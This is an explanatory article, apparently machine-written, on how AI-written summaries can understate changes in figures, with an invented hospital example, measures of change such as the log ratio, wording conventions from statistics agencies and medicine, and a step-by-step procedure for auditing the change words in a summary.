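# Softening language that misreports the size of change in AI-written summaries

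## What it means to understate a change

Many people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize documents. These documents often compare figures from two dates, and the summary has to describe each change in a few words. A summary understates a change when its wording suggests a smaller change than the document's figures support. A single adverb or verb can do this even when every number around it is correct.

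Take an invented hospital that treated the same number of patients in each of two quarters. Its quarterly report contains these figures:

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Infections caught in hospital | 40 | 62 |
| Median emergency wait | 182 minutes | 187 minutes |
| Staff vacancies | 3.0% of posts | 6.0% of posts |
| Patient falls | 9 | 12 |

A manager gives the report to an AI system and gets back this summary: "Infections were broadly stable and emergency waits little changed. Staff vacancies edged up. Falls were stable."

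Because the hospital treated the same number of patients in both quarters, a rise in the infection count is also a rise in the rate, and a reader can compare the two columns directly. If the hospital had treated twice as many patients in the second quarter, 62 infections would mean a lower risk for each patient.

### Measuring the change

The UK Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), a guide for people who write about official figures, advises giving a change's direction, absolute size and relative size. The absolute change is the new value minus the old one, in the units of the measure, such as 22 more infections, 5 more minutes or 3 more falls. The relative change is that difference divided by the starting value. To express it as a percentage, Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021) divides the later number by the earlier one, subtracts 1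 and multiplies by 100. Infections rose from 40 to 62, and 62 ÷ 40 is 1.55, so the rise is 55%.

Stating a change relative to the starting value lets readers compare unlike things. *When to Plummet and When to Soar* (Smiley, Plachouras and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a $3 price rise, which adds 0.01% to a $30,000 car and 100% to fuel that cost $3. But a percentage on its own can also make a few events look like a trend, as with the hospital's 33% rise in falls, which was three more falls.

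Staff vacancies are already measured as a percentage, so describing how they changed requires the percentage point, the unit for the difference between two percentages. *Percentages and percentage points*, a page in the style manual of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), gives the example of a value of 10%, which becomes 9% if it falls by 1 percentage point but 9.9% if it falls by 1%. The hospital's vacancies rose by 3 percentage points, from 3% to 6%, which means they doubled, a relative rise of 100%. Both descriptions are correct, but "edged up" sounds natural next to "3 points" and strange next to "doubled". The same change looks smaller still when measured by filled posts, which went from 97% to 94%, a relative fall of about 3%.

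The size of a percentage change also depends on its direction, because it is measured against the starting value. Infections that go from 40 to 62 rise by 55%, but infections that go from 62 back to 40 fall by only 35%. Cole and Altman (2017), in *What is a percentage difference?*, illustrate this with a married couple 188 cm and 94 cm tall. He was 100% taller than her, and she was 50% shorter than him. They accept that for two measurements taken some time apart, the first is the obvious base, so reporting the 55% is fine. But using a single rule for rises and falls is a problem, because a rule that flags any change above 40% would catch the rise in infections and miss its exact reversal.

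Successive percentage changes can't simply be added. Cole and Altman describe a premature baby whose weight rises 10% in each of two weeks, leaving her 21% heavier rather than the 20% one might expect. If she gains 10% and then loses 10%, she ends at 99% of her starting weight.

The log ratio avoids both problems. It is the natural logarithm of the new value divided by the old, ln(new ÷ old). For the rise in infections it is ln(62 ÷ 40) = 0.44, and for the reversal it is ln(40 ÷ 62) = −0.44, the same size with the opposite sign. Successive log ratios add up, so four quarterly log ratios sum exactly to the log ratio for the year. In a companion note, *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms*, Cole and Altman (2017) multiply the log ratio by 100 to get a symmetric percentage. British men are on average 8.4% taller than women, and women are 7.7% shorter than men, but on the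 log scale the difference is 8.04% in either direction.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. Suppose a measure of change *f* depends only on the ratio of new to old, and the measure of two successive changes is the sum of their separate measures. Then *f*(*pq*) = *f*(*p*) + *f*(*q*) for any ratios *p* and *q*, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are multiples of the logarithm. For small changes, the log ratio almost equals the ordinary relative change, which makes it easy to read. For large changes, the two differ more. A doubling is a relative change of 1 (100%) but has a log ratio of 0.69.

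| Measure | Absolute change | Relative change | Relative change if reversed | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | +22 | +55% | −35% | 0.44 |
| Median wait | +5 minutes | +2.7% | −2.7% | 0.03 |
| Vacancies | +3 percentage points | +100% | −50% | 0.69 |
| Falls | +3 | +33% | −25% | 0.29 |

The log ratio needs two positive numbers, so it cannot describe a ward that went from no falls to three, or a company that went from profit to loss. Few readers know it, and it is better suited to checking a summary than to appearing in one. No column of the table can show whether the four phrases in the manager's summary were fair, because that depends on a threshold for each measure. The Government Statistical Service points out that one user may find a short-term change material while another sees only noise.

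### Words that carry a size

A change word is a word or phrase that conveys how much something changed. Some change words, such as "stable", "unchanged" and "flat", mean no change at all. Writers often loosen them, as in "broadly stable" or "little changed", which leaves unclear how much movement is allowed. Careful human writers do this too. The Government Analysis Function's *Writing about data* (2025), official advice for British analysts, reprints a passage on wild birds as a good example. The passage gives a 16% decline since 1970, then describes two of the indicators as "relatively stable" or in shallow decline for a long stretch. It gives no figure for that stretch, so a reader cannot tell how far those two moved.

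Degree words, such as "slight", "modest" and "sharply", strengthen or weaken the word they modify. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, draws on a standard grammar of English that calls the strengthening words amplifiers and the weakening ones, such as "slightly" and "somewhat", downtoners. When a downtoner replaces a number, readers cannot tell what scale the writer had in mind. *Compliant toddlers and minor train delays*, a note by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, warns that a change one person calls "small" could make a great difference to someone else. It advises writers to avoid such words where they can, to clarify them where they cannot, and to ask whether a word might minimise something important. The regulator had just dealt with exaggeration, concluding that "vast" and "overwhelming" could mislead as descriptions of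 figures on the sex of domestic abuse victims.

Some verbs imply the size of a change as well as its direction. "Edged up" and "soared" both mean "rose", but "soared" implies a much larger rise. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Verb Selection for Data-to-Text Generation*, collected 21,766 pairs of a verb and a percentage change from three years of the *Wall Street Journal*. The median change was 5.5% for "ease", 6% for "slip", 9.4% for "rise", 34% for "plunge" and 35% for "soar". In a much larger archive of Reuters news, Smiley and colleagues found that writers used "edge up" for very small percentage changes.

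Readers seem to share these habits, at least loosely. Smiley and colleagues showed people 2,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb. In each pair, the percentage fell within one verb's usual range and outside the other's. People found the verb used within its usual range more natural in 709 of 1,000 pairs about rises and 663 of 1,000 about falls, where guessing would give about 500. That leaves plenty of disagreement, and people were judging how natural a sentence sounded, which is a looser test than whether it was accurate.

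The ranges also overlap. In the *Wall Street Journal* data, the middle half of the changes described with "fall" ran from about 4% to 24%, and for "plunge" from about 15% to 58%, so either verb fits a 20% drop. Zhang and colleagues add that a count like this captures how journalists use these verbs, which may not match how readers understand them. It can show that a verb is unusual for a given change, but it can't determine what the verb should mean in a hospital report.

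### Understatement and other errors

Faithfulness is agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. If the hospital had miscounted and the real number of infections was 45, a summary that gave a rise from 40 to 62 would still be faithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) treats any part of a summary that the source does not support as a hallucination. It distinguishes hallucinations that add material from outside the source from those that misrepresent material in the source. A badly chosen change word is the second kind, since it misdescribes a change that the source reports.

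Understatement is a change word that conveys a smaller change than the source supports, and overstatement is one that conveys a larger change. Several other errors can look similar. Suppose a source gives a town's population as 50,000 ten years ago and 30,000 now:

| Error | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| Understatement | "The population dipped." |
| Wrong number | "The population fell to 40,000." |
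| Wrong direction | "The population grew." |
| Omission | Nothing about the population |
| Altered certainty | "The population may have fallen." |

Had the population gone from 50,000 to 49,500, "the population collapsed" would be an overstatement.

Some cases are borderline. A summary that calls a large fall "stable" loses the direction of the change as well as its size. It makes sense to count this as understatement, because "stable" implies that the size of the change was about zero. Omitting a figure can also understate a change. "Vacancies rose by 3 percentage points" is true of the hospital and contains no softening, but without the starting figure a reader can't tell that vacancies doubled.

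Certainty is the easiest of these to confuse with size, because in ordinary talk people often soften a statement in both ways at once. Words like "may", "probably" and "proves" show how certain a claim is. The linguist Axel Hübler separated certainty from size in 1983, according to *Hedging*, an overview of research on cautious language hosted by the European University Viadrina. He called "It is a bit cold in here" an understatement, since it plays down the cold. He reserved the word "hedge" for sentences like "It is cold in Alaska, I suppose", which weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without making the cold sound milder. A study of how physicians talk made a similar distinction between "his feet were sort of blue" and "I think his feet were blue".

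Separating words that soften the size of a change from words that express doubt is useful for checking a summary, because the two are tested against different evidence. A thermometer can show that "a bit cold" was too weak, but it cannot test "I suppose". In a real example from the Government Statistical Service, British road deaths fell between two years by an amount small enough for natural variation to explain. "Deaths fell, but chance could account for it" keeps the change separate from the doubt about it, while "Deaths were stable" merges the two, so readers don't learn that the count fell. *Hedging* is sceptical that the distinction gains much, since speakers use both kinds of wording to make a sentence easier to accept, and it agrees with a critic who thought the distinction holds only in the abstract. That may be right for a study of conversation.

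### Correct figures under a misleading word

Suppose the manager's summary had instead read: "Infections were broadly stable, at 62 compared with 40." Both figures match the source. A reader who knows about hospital infections may notice that the wording doesn't fit the figures and work out the percentage increase. A reader who doesn't know whether 22 extra infections is a lot has to rely on "broadly stable", which comes before the figures and adds a judgement they don't contain.

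*Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009) describes four experiments on a related kind of label. Researchers added boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of figures such as the quality of care, and these additions robustly influenced people's judgements and choices about health. The labels marked figures as good or bad and did not describe a change over time, so the experiments bear on "broadly stable" only by analogy.

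A check that compares each number in the summary with the source would pass the sentence about infections. A checker that gives only a yes or no for each sentence would not show how serious an error is. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out that FactCC, an automatic tool that labels each sentence as supported or unsupported by the source, cannot distinguish a mild rewording from a complete fabrication. Understatement comes in degrees, and readers most need to know how far the word is from the number.

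### How a language model comes by its wording

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In the process, the model picks up human habits of phrasing, including which verbs tend to go with which percentages. Developers then have people, or sometimes other models, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score an answer to a request by predicting how well the judges would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. When the judges are people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the score is based on the judges' preferences, it reflects the accuracy of a word describing a change only to the extent that the judges checked that word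 against the numbers.

Tabach tested how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 interprets degree words. He told the model that architects should spend more time on innovation, using one of ten words, such as "slightly" or "substantially", to describe how much more, and the model had to set the share of time as a number. With randomness set to zero, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" each produced 50% in all 30 runs. "Drastically" and "dramatically" typically produced 70%, and "moderately" produced 45%, less than "slightly". When the instruction included a current share of 75%, the median answer was 80% for each of the ten words.

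The test has a model turn words into numbers, the reverse of what a summary does, and it covers only one small model and one task. It does show the model treating several change words as interchangeable where a reader might expect a difference. Tabach suggests that the model's answers may tend towards 50% because the figure is common in training text or because RLHF rewards moderate answers, but leaves the question open.

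## Deciding what "stable" and "slight" may mean

Before a checker can show that "stable" is the wrong word for a 55% rise in infections, they have to decide how much change "stable" allows. A word table records the range of changes that each change word may describe for a given measure. It starts from the smallest change that matters, the threshold below which a change makes no practical difference to the reader. The checker should write the table before reading the summary, because afterwards it is easy to pick a range that makes the summary's wording right or wrong.

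Dictionaries don't give such ranges. Experiments and collections of real writing can narrow them down, and some professions have fixed their own.

### How people use the words

Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) built *SlopeSeeker*, a search tool that finds stock charts matching requests such as "stocks that increased slowly". To do this, they needed to know how steep a line people have in mind when they use such words. Eighty people, recruited through a mailing list at an analytics software company, saw up to 41 words one at a time: 17 for falls, 14 for rises and 10 for roughly flat lines, including "stable" and "constant". For each word, they clicked every arrow that fit, out of 13 running from straight down to straight up in steps of about 15 degrees. Their 5,346 choices overlapped heavily. People chose each arrow for at least 16 different words, and for 21 on average.

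A second experiment, with 37 people, added adverbs to the 31 words for rises and falls. Each person picked an arrow for a plain verb, then chose arrows for the same verb with "slowly", "gradually", "quickly" and "sharply". Dividing the angle chosen with the adverb by the angle chosen without it gives the adverb's multiplier. One person put "dropping" at 48 degrees below the horizontal and "sharply dropping" at 88, a multiplier of about 1.8. Across all participants, the distribution of multipliers peaked at 0.4 for "slowly", 0.6 for "gradually", 1.3 for "quickly" and 1.5 for "sharply".

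The study's design produced some of this pattern. The tool did not let people give the modified verb the same arrow as the plain one, and the researchers threw out answers in which "slowly" made a slope steeper or "sharply" made it gentler. But 93.4% of the answers remained, so people largely agreed on whether each adverb makes a slope steeper or gentler. They agreed less on which combinations make sense. Participants rejected phrases, such as "slowly plunging", 144 times, but others accepted each of those phrases.

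These angles don't convert into percentages. A line that rises at 45 degrees on a square chart rises at about 18 degrees if the same data are plotted on a chart three times as wide as it is tall. Bendeck and colleagues also left the flat words out of the adverb experiment because they did not expect an adverb to turn "constant" into a slope, but a summary checker has to judge phrases like "broadly stable". They did not test "slightly" either. A word table can take the order of the adverbs from this study, but it has to get their sizes elsewhere.

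Weather forecasts offer a closer match, because both the words and the numbers behind them survive. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, collected 1,099 forecasts that crews on offshore oil rigs had received from five forecasters, along with the computer predictions the forecasters had in front of them. Only one forecaster used "freshening", for a moderate increase in wind from a low or moderate start. All five mostly used "by midday" to mean noon, but they differed on "by evening". One most often meant midnight, in 35 of 61 uses, and meant 6 p.m. only once, while two others most often meant 6 p.m.

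In the same project, two experts described 38 stretches of sensor readings from gas turbines and never produced the same description. For one stretch, one expert wrote "Generally steady with a slow rising trend" before mentioning the noise, while the other called it a rising trend with noise. Anyone checking a summary of that stretch could have found expert support for either "steady" or "rising".

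Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, report that forecasters preferred different near-synonyms and meant different things by the same word. The researchers thought this could confuse readers, so they built a program that wrote forecasts using fixed rules for turning data into words. It avoided words that only a few forecasters used or that forecasters understood differently. Forecast users preferred its texts to the human ones, partly because of the word choice. The program's rules were in effect a word table, so this preference is the best evidence that readers benefit from one, though these readers were specialists who repeatedly saw the same kind of text.

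### Whether a vague word can be wrong

One could argue for giving up on defining "stable" because experts can't agree on "steady". On this view, "stable" has no correct range, and a checker who marks it as an error is only enforcing personal taste.

The objection is right about the middle of a word's range, but people agree more about the extremes. Of the 149 uses of "by evening" in the forecasts, 136 referred to 6 p.m., 9 p.m. or midnight, and none to 9 a.m. Reiter and Sripada also asked 21 staff and postgraduate students at a university which of several people "knows Java", a programming language. All 21 said no for someone who had only heard that Java was popular, and yes for someone who could write complex programs but sometimes looked up details. Thirteen said yes for a person who could write only simple, self-contained programs.

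"Broadly stable" works in much the same way. Few people would object to it for a rise from 40 infections to 41, and reasonable people could differ over a rise from 40 to 45. A range that included a rise from 40 to 62 would leave "stable" with almost no meaning in a report on infections. To allow for disputed cases, a checker can write two tables, one strict and one lenient, and count a phrase as an understatement only if both rule it out.

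### Ranges that professions have fixed

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses "changed little" for a change that was not statistically significant at the 90% level. Such a change is below the threshold that sampling error alone would exceed only about one time in ten if nothing had really changed. The bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* gives the example of September 2025, when the rate rose from 4.3% to 4.4%. Before rounding, the rise was 0.12 percentage points, less than the 0.21 needed for significance, so the bureau wrote that unemployment "changed little".

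For the number of jobs on company and government payrolls, the threshold is about 122,000 in a month. The wording in the bureau's monthly releases varies roughly with the size of the change, both below and above that threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote "edged up" in *The Employment Situation* (2025) for September 2025, "changed little" in *The Employment Situation* (2026) for December 2025, and "rose" in *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October 2026. For November 2026 it wrote "essentially unchanged", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). The intervals below apply the 2026 margin of 122,000 to all four months.

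| Month | Estimated change in jobs | Bureau's wording | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | −6,000 | "essentially unchanged" | −128,000 to +116,000 |
| December 2025 | +50,000 | "changed little" | −72,000 to +172,000 |
| September 2025 | +119,000 | "edged up" | −3,000 to +241,000 |
| October 2026 | +165,000 | "rose" | +43,000 to +287,000 |

The ladder is less regular for other measures. In October 2026, overtime in manufacturing "edged up" by 0.1 hour to 3.1 hours a week, while the average working week of production and nonsupervisory employees "declined" by 0.1 hour to 33.8 hours. The milder verb, "edged up", described a change about ten times larger in relative terms.

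The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes a survey of economic conditions called the Beige Book eight times a year. Much of it comes from conversations with businesses. It describes growth as "slight", "modest", "moderate" or "strong", in roughly ascending order, but the words don't stand for fixed percentages. A regular reader can tell that "moderate" is an improvement on "modest" but can't check either word against a number.

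Cancer trials use a much stricter convention. Under RECIST 1.1, the standard rules for judging whether tumours respond to treatment, doctors add up the diameters of up to five chosen tumours. The disease has progressed if that sum is at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest sum recorded during the trial, or if a new tumour appears. It has partly responded if the sum is at least 30% below its starting value. "Stable disease" means anything in between.

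"Stable disease" covers a wide range of changes in tumour size. Suppose a patient's one measured tumour grows from 50 mm across to 59.5 mm, a rise of 19%. With no new tumours, this counts as stable disease. But a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its diameter, and 1.19³ is about 1.69, so a spherical tumour would now have about 69% more volume. A tumour that shrinks by 29% in diameter also counts as stable, though a spherical one would have lost about 64% of its volume.

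A summary that reports "stable disease" for that patient follows the trial's rules. Shortening the phrase to "the tumour has not changed" turns a technical category into a false everyday claim. A word table should therefore list such terms separately, with their definitions, and should not apply their wide ranges to everyday uses of the same words.

GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use to rate evidence, bases its wording on how much an effect matters to patients. It describes differences between groups of patients rather than changes over time, but the same method can be used for both. A treatment with a trivial effect or none "results in little to no difference". One with a small but important effect reduces or increases an outcome "slightly", a moderate effect is described with the verb alone, and a large effect gets the word "large". Reviewers add certainty wording separately,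 as in "The drug probably reduces pain slightly". In this system, "slightly" means that the effect is big enough to matter, but a busy reader might take it to mean nearly the opposite.

### Why "no significant change" is not "no change"

Under the bureau's rule, "changed little" in a jobs release means that the survey could not distinguish the change from chance, whereas under GRADE's, "little to no difference" means that the effect is too small to matter. These meanings are easy to confuse in a summary.

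The estimate that the U.S. lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* puts the 90% interval for a monthly change at plus or minus 122,000, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 128,000 jobs to a gain of 116,000. The headline of PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports a loss as fact, but the survey cannot show that employers cut any jobs on balance. "Stalls" is easier to defend because it compares November with the 90,000 new jobs that economists had expected, not with zero, but a gain of 90,000 also lies inside the interval. The interval covers only sampling error, and the same report also revised September and October down by a combined 78,000 jobs.

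Small changes can also add up while each one stays under the threshold. The monthly change in the unemployment rate was significant only twice between January 2024 and March 2026, according to the bureau's fact sheet. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* describes a clear upward shift that began after July 2023 and continued through 2024, and another notable increase in mid- to late 2025. Someone who read only "changed little" each month could have missed this. RECIST avoids the problem by measuring growth from the smallest sum so far, so a tumour that grows 8% between each pair of scans passes the 20% mark at the third scan after its low point. If each scan were compared only with the previous one, the tumour would be classified as stable indefinitely.

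For counts of events, a short formula gives the interval. Let *a* be the earlier count and *b* the later one, over periods with equal exposure, such as the same number of patients. The approximate 95% interval for the log ratio is

ln(*b*/*a*) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If events occur independently at a steady rate, the variance of a count is about equal to the count, and the variance of its logarithm is about 1 divided by the count. For two separate counts, the variances of the logarithms add to give 1/*a* + 1/*b*, and the square root of that sum is the standard error. The approximation is poor for very small counts and fails if either is zero. It also gives too narrow an interval when events cluster, as infections do in an outbreak.

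For the invented hospital's infections, the formula gives 0.44 ± 0.40, or 0.04 to 0.84, which converts back to a rise of between 4% and 131%. For its patient falls, which went from 9 to 12, the interval runs from −0.58 to 1.15, or from a 44% drop to a 216% rise. The change in falls is not significant, but that doesn't show that falls were "stable", because the figures are also compatible with a doubled risk.

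An equivalence test can show whether "stable" is justified. The analyst first sets the smallest change that matters, *d*, on the log scale. If the whole confidence interval lies between −*d* and +*d*, the data rule out any change large enough to matter, at the chosen level of confidence. Analysts often use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, so the 95% interval is stricter.

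The same test works in plain units. "Little changed" is justified for a reader who cares only about monthly changes of 150,000 jobs or more, because the November interval lies entirely within those limits, but not for a reader who cares about changes of 100,000.

Suppose that for counts a change of about 10% either way matters, so that *d* is 0.10:

| Earlier and later count | 95% interval for the log ratio | What the counts support |
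|---|---|---|
| 40 and 62 | 0.04 to 0.84 | A rise, of very uncertain size |
| 9 and 12 | −0.58 to 1.15 | Neither a rise nor stability |
| 400,000 and 404,000 | 0.006 to 0.014 | A rise too small to matter |

The last row shows the opposite mistake. A change can be statistically significant and still be small enough to call "little changed", because very large counts make very small differences detectable. Small counts are the bigger problem for a hospital. Even with the same number of infections in two quarters, it would need at least 769 in each for the interval to fit within 0.10 either way.

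The test applies to claims about the underlying risk, so it doesn't rule out "stable" as a description of recorded counts. A summary can correctly report that the hospital recorded 40 infections in both quarters, or that falls went from 9 to 12, without implying anything about whether patients are safer.

### Writing the table

A checker has four things to settle for each measure: the baseline, the unit, the treatment of noise and the stakes.

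The right word for a change can depend on the baseline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test* (2026) compares the size of the US labour force in October 2026 with several earlier months. The labour force was up 1,589,000 from July, which was statistically significant, but the increases of 421,000 from September and 688,000 from April were not. "Little changed" and "grew" are therefore both correct for October, depending on the starting month. A word table should name the comparison its readers rely on, and a summary that uses a different one should state it. The checker also needs to know whether the two figures measure the same thing. The share of Americans in the labour force fell by 0.62 percentage points in the year to March 2026, but 0.4 of that came from new population estimates. After the bureau removed this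 effect, the remaining 0.22 was not significant.

The same change can be small by one measure and large by another, as with the diameter and volume of a tumour. The best measure is usually the one closest to what the reader cares about. For a manager who has to fill empty posts, that is the number of empty posts rather than the share of posts filled.

Noise varies between groups as well as between measures. Teenage unemployment in the United States fell by 0.6 percentage points in October 2026, and the bureau described this as "little or no change" because a change had to reach 2.1 points to be significant. For adult women, a fall of 0.53 points over nine months was significant. A single threshold would be too strict for one group or too loose for the other.

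Stakes are the hardest to put into numbers. Reiter and Sripada considered a proposal to choose each word by weighing the chance that readers will misunderstand it and the harm that would result. They thought it might just be possible to measure the chance, but probably not the harm, because nobody could specify exactly how readers would use the text. In practice, the threshold has to come from someone who acts on the report. In a hospital, that could be the infection team, which knows how large a rise would lead it to investigate. For very rare and serious events, such as a transfusion of the wrong blood type, any increase may matter, and the table should require the count instead of a change word.

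A table for the hospital's infections might look like this. It compares this quarter with the previous one, and the number of patients is the same in both. The infection team has set the smallest change that matters at a log ratio of 0.10. The other cut-offs are also choices, and another team could reasonably set them differently.

| Wording | Log ratio, ignoring sign | If a rise | If a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
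| "Unchanged" | 0 | None | None |
| "Broadly stable", "little changed" | Below 0.10 | Below 11% | Below 10% |
| "Rose slightly", "edged down" | 0.10 to 0.20 | 11% to 22% | 10% to 18% |
| "Rose", "fell" | 0.10 or more | 11% or more | 10% or more |
| "Rose sharply", "fell sharply" | Above 0.40 | Above 49% | Above 33% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. A plain "rose" doesn't indicate size, so it may describe any rise that matters, and the table needs to restrict only words that do indicate size. The hospital's rise in infections has a log ratio of 0.44, so the table allows "rose sharply", and it would allow "fell sharply" for a fall of the same size. That log ratio is more than four times the limit of 0.10 for "broadly stable", and it would still be too large if a more lenient table doubled the limit to 0.20.

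The table also needs a rule for counts too small to support any claim about risk. For the hospital's falls, the rule could require both counts without a change word, as in "12 falls, compared with 9". The checker can apply the equivalence test to any added claim that the risk of falling was stable, and that claim fails the test.

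## Checking a summary against its numbers

With a word table ready, a checker can audit a summary in six steps: find every change word, identify the measure and the two dates behind each one, retrieve the two values, compute the change in code, consult the word table, and record a verdict. Each step relies on the ones before it, so a checker who picks the wrong pair of figures will get the wrong change even if the arithmetic is correct.

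### The audit, step by step

A checker who looks for numbers will miss many change words. None of the four phrases in the hospital manager's summary, for example, comes with a digit. "Stable" and "edged up" are easy to spot, but "remains" and "still" are harder, because "staffing remains tight" also implies that little has changed. One test is to delete the word and see whether the reader loses any idea of how much the measure moved. Searching for common change words saves time but returns false hits, such as "stable angina", which is a diagnosis.

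Two people should search some of the summaries separately so that their lists can be compared to estimate how many change words both missed. Suppose one finds 40 change words, the other finds 36, and 32 appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the total is about 40 × 36 ÷ 32 = 45. Together they found 44, so they probably missed about one. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same hard-to-spot words.

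The next step is to work out what each word refers to. "Emergency waits little changed" could describe the median wait or the share of patients who waited more than four hours, and it could compare this quarter with the last one or with the same quarter a year ago. *MI-CXR* (2026), a test of how well models compare a series of chest X-rays, reports a similar problem in its own questions. Most of the failures came from descriptions of change with no clear time boundary, such as gradual trends, so those categories were dropped and new questions were written. An auditor can't rewrite the summary but can work through each reasonable reading. The ambiguity matters only if the readings lead to different verdicts, in which case the phrase is undecidable.

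The checker also has to confirm whose figures they are. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about company filings. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, it answered with figures from a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker. An automatic check approved the answer because every number matched the assistant's notes. An audit tends to reveal this kind of mistake when two checkers retrieve different figures for the same phrase.

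For the same reason, the values should come from the original document, not from an extract or notes the model worked from. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested this by changing one figure in each of 60 passages and having Mistral-7B, a small language model, answer questions from the altered text. Comparing its answers with the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, while comparing them with the originals caught 77%. In a test of DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, on 40 passages, the same comparisons caught 68% and 90%. The 77% and 90% figures are best cases, because the researchers already had the correct passage for each question.

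Rounding can make a ratio uncertain even when the source is right. The hospital gives its vacancy rates as 3.0% and 6.0%, so the true ratio lies between about 1.95 and 2.05. If it had printed 3% and 6%, the ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.6. The checker should carry that range through the calculation and see whether the verdict is the same at both ends.

The calculation itself belongs in code. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave three language models financial problems that included percentage changes, margins and averages, and compared their answers with Python's:

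| Calculator | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Python | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-5 | 49 of 50 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 29 of 100 |

Mistral-7B got none of the quarterly or yearly percentage changes right. It reported a fall from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, which is −9.44%, as a rise of 6.83%. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign. GPT-5's one mistake was in an average. Larger models now mostly get these calculations right, but code is faster and gives the same answer every time. Entering the two periods in the wrong order still flips every sign, so the checker should first test the code on a change with a known answer. A batch of "wrong direction" verdicts on sensible-looking summaries suggests this mistake.

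If the table has no entry for a word in the summary, such as "ticked up", someone who hasn't seen the figures should set its range. The verdict must then be based on the figures, whatever the word implies. Some automatic tools do the reverse. For example, the instructions for labelling brain-scan reports in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) let a change word override the measurements, so a tumour described as "stable" counts as stable even though it grew from 1.1 cm to 1.2 cm.

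The checker then records one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The change is within the word's range |
| Understated | The change is larger than the word's range allows |
| Overstated | The change is smaller than the word's range allows |
| Wrong direction | The word implies a rise and the figure fell, or the reverse |
| Undecidable | A value is missing, the wording has conflicting readings, or the counts are too small |

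Counts need an extra rule because they vary by chance. One reasonable rule is to mark a word as an understatement only if the recorded change exceeds the word's range and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two counts excludes 1 (no change). If the interval includes both 1 and changes too large for the word, the verdict is undecidable. Checkers may be tempted to use "undecidable" for any difficult case, so they should write down the reason each time. Many undecidable verdicts with the same reason point to a problem with the source or an earlier step.

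*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes a useful model for the log. Its system, EDAgent, writes reports about tables of data. For each finding, it records the computed result, a feature of the data that could make the result misleading, the charts used to examine it, a decision to retain, qualify or reconsider the finding, and the final wording. The log for a summary audit would record the phrase, the measure, the dates, both values and where they appear in the source, the computed change, the word's range and the verdict. Another person could then repeat the check without starting again.

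### The hospital summary

The table below checks the manager's four phrases. The ranges already set for infections also apply to vacancies. For waits, the assumption is that the hospital chose 5% as the smallest change that matters.

| Phrase | Values | Ratio | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections "broadly stable" | 40 and 62 | 1.55 | Word allows rises below 11%; interval 1.04 to 2.31 | Understated |
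| Waits "little changed" | 182 and 187 minutes | 1.03 | Word allows changes below 5% | Supported |
| Vacancies "edged up" | 3.0% and 6.0% | 2.00 | Word allows rises up to 22% | Understated |
| Falls "stable" | 9 and 12 | 1.33 | Interval 0.56 to 3.16 | Undecidable |

Infections rose well past the limit for "broadly stable", and the interval excludes 1. The manager could point out that the underlying risk may hardly have changed, because the bottom of the interval, a 4% rise, is within that limit. But the interval also includes a risk that more than doubled, so it can't justify calling infections stable. The finding that risk rose at all is less secure, because an interval only about 10% wider would include 1, and an outbreak could easily widen it that much. The verdict would then be undecidable, but "broadly stable" would still have no support.

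Waits rose by 5 minutes, or 2.7%, and would have had to rise by about 9 minutes to reach the 5% threshold. Auditors of company accounts often start from 5% too. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) describes it as a rule of thumb for whether an error is large enough to matter, and cites guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that no numerical threshold can settle this alone. "Supported" also applies only to the median wait, which would be the same even if the patients who waited longest had waited hours longer.

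"Edged up" is the wrong phrase for vacancies, because the manager has twice as many posts to fill. If the hospital has 1,000 posts, that means 60 vacancies instead of 30. The vacancy rate covers every post, so it has no sampling error.

The figures for falls don't show whether the risk rose or stayed stable. The checker should record that the data don't support "stable" and that the counts are too small to show how far off it is. Recording an understatement would imply that the risk is known to have risen.

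### What rules, models and people catch

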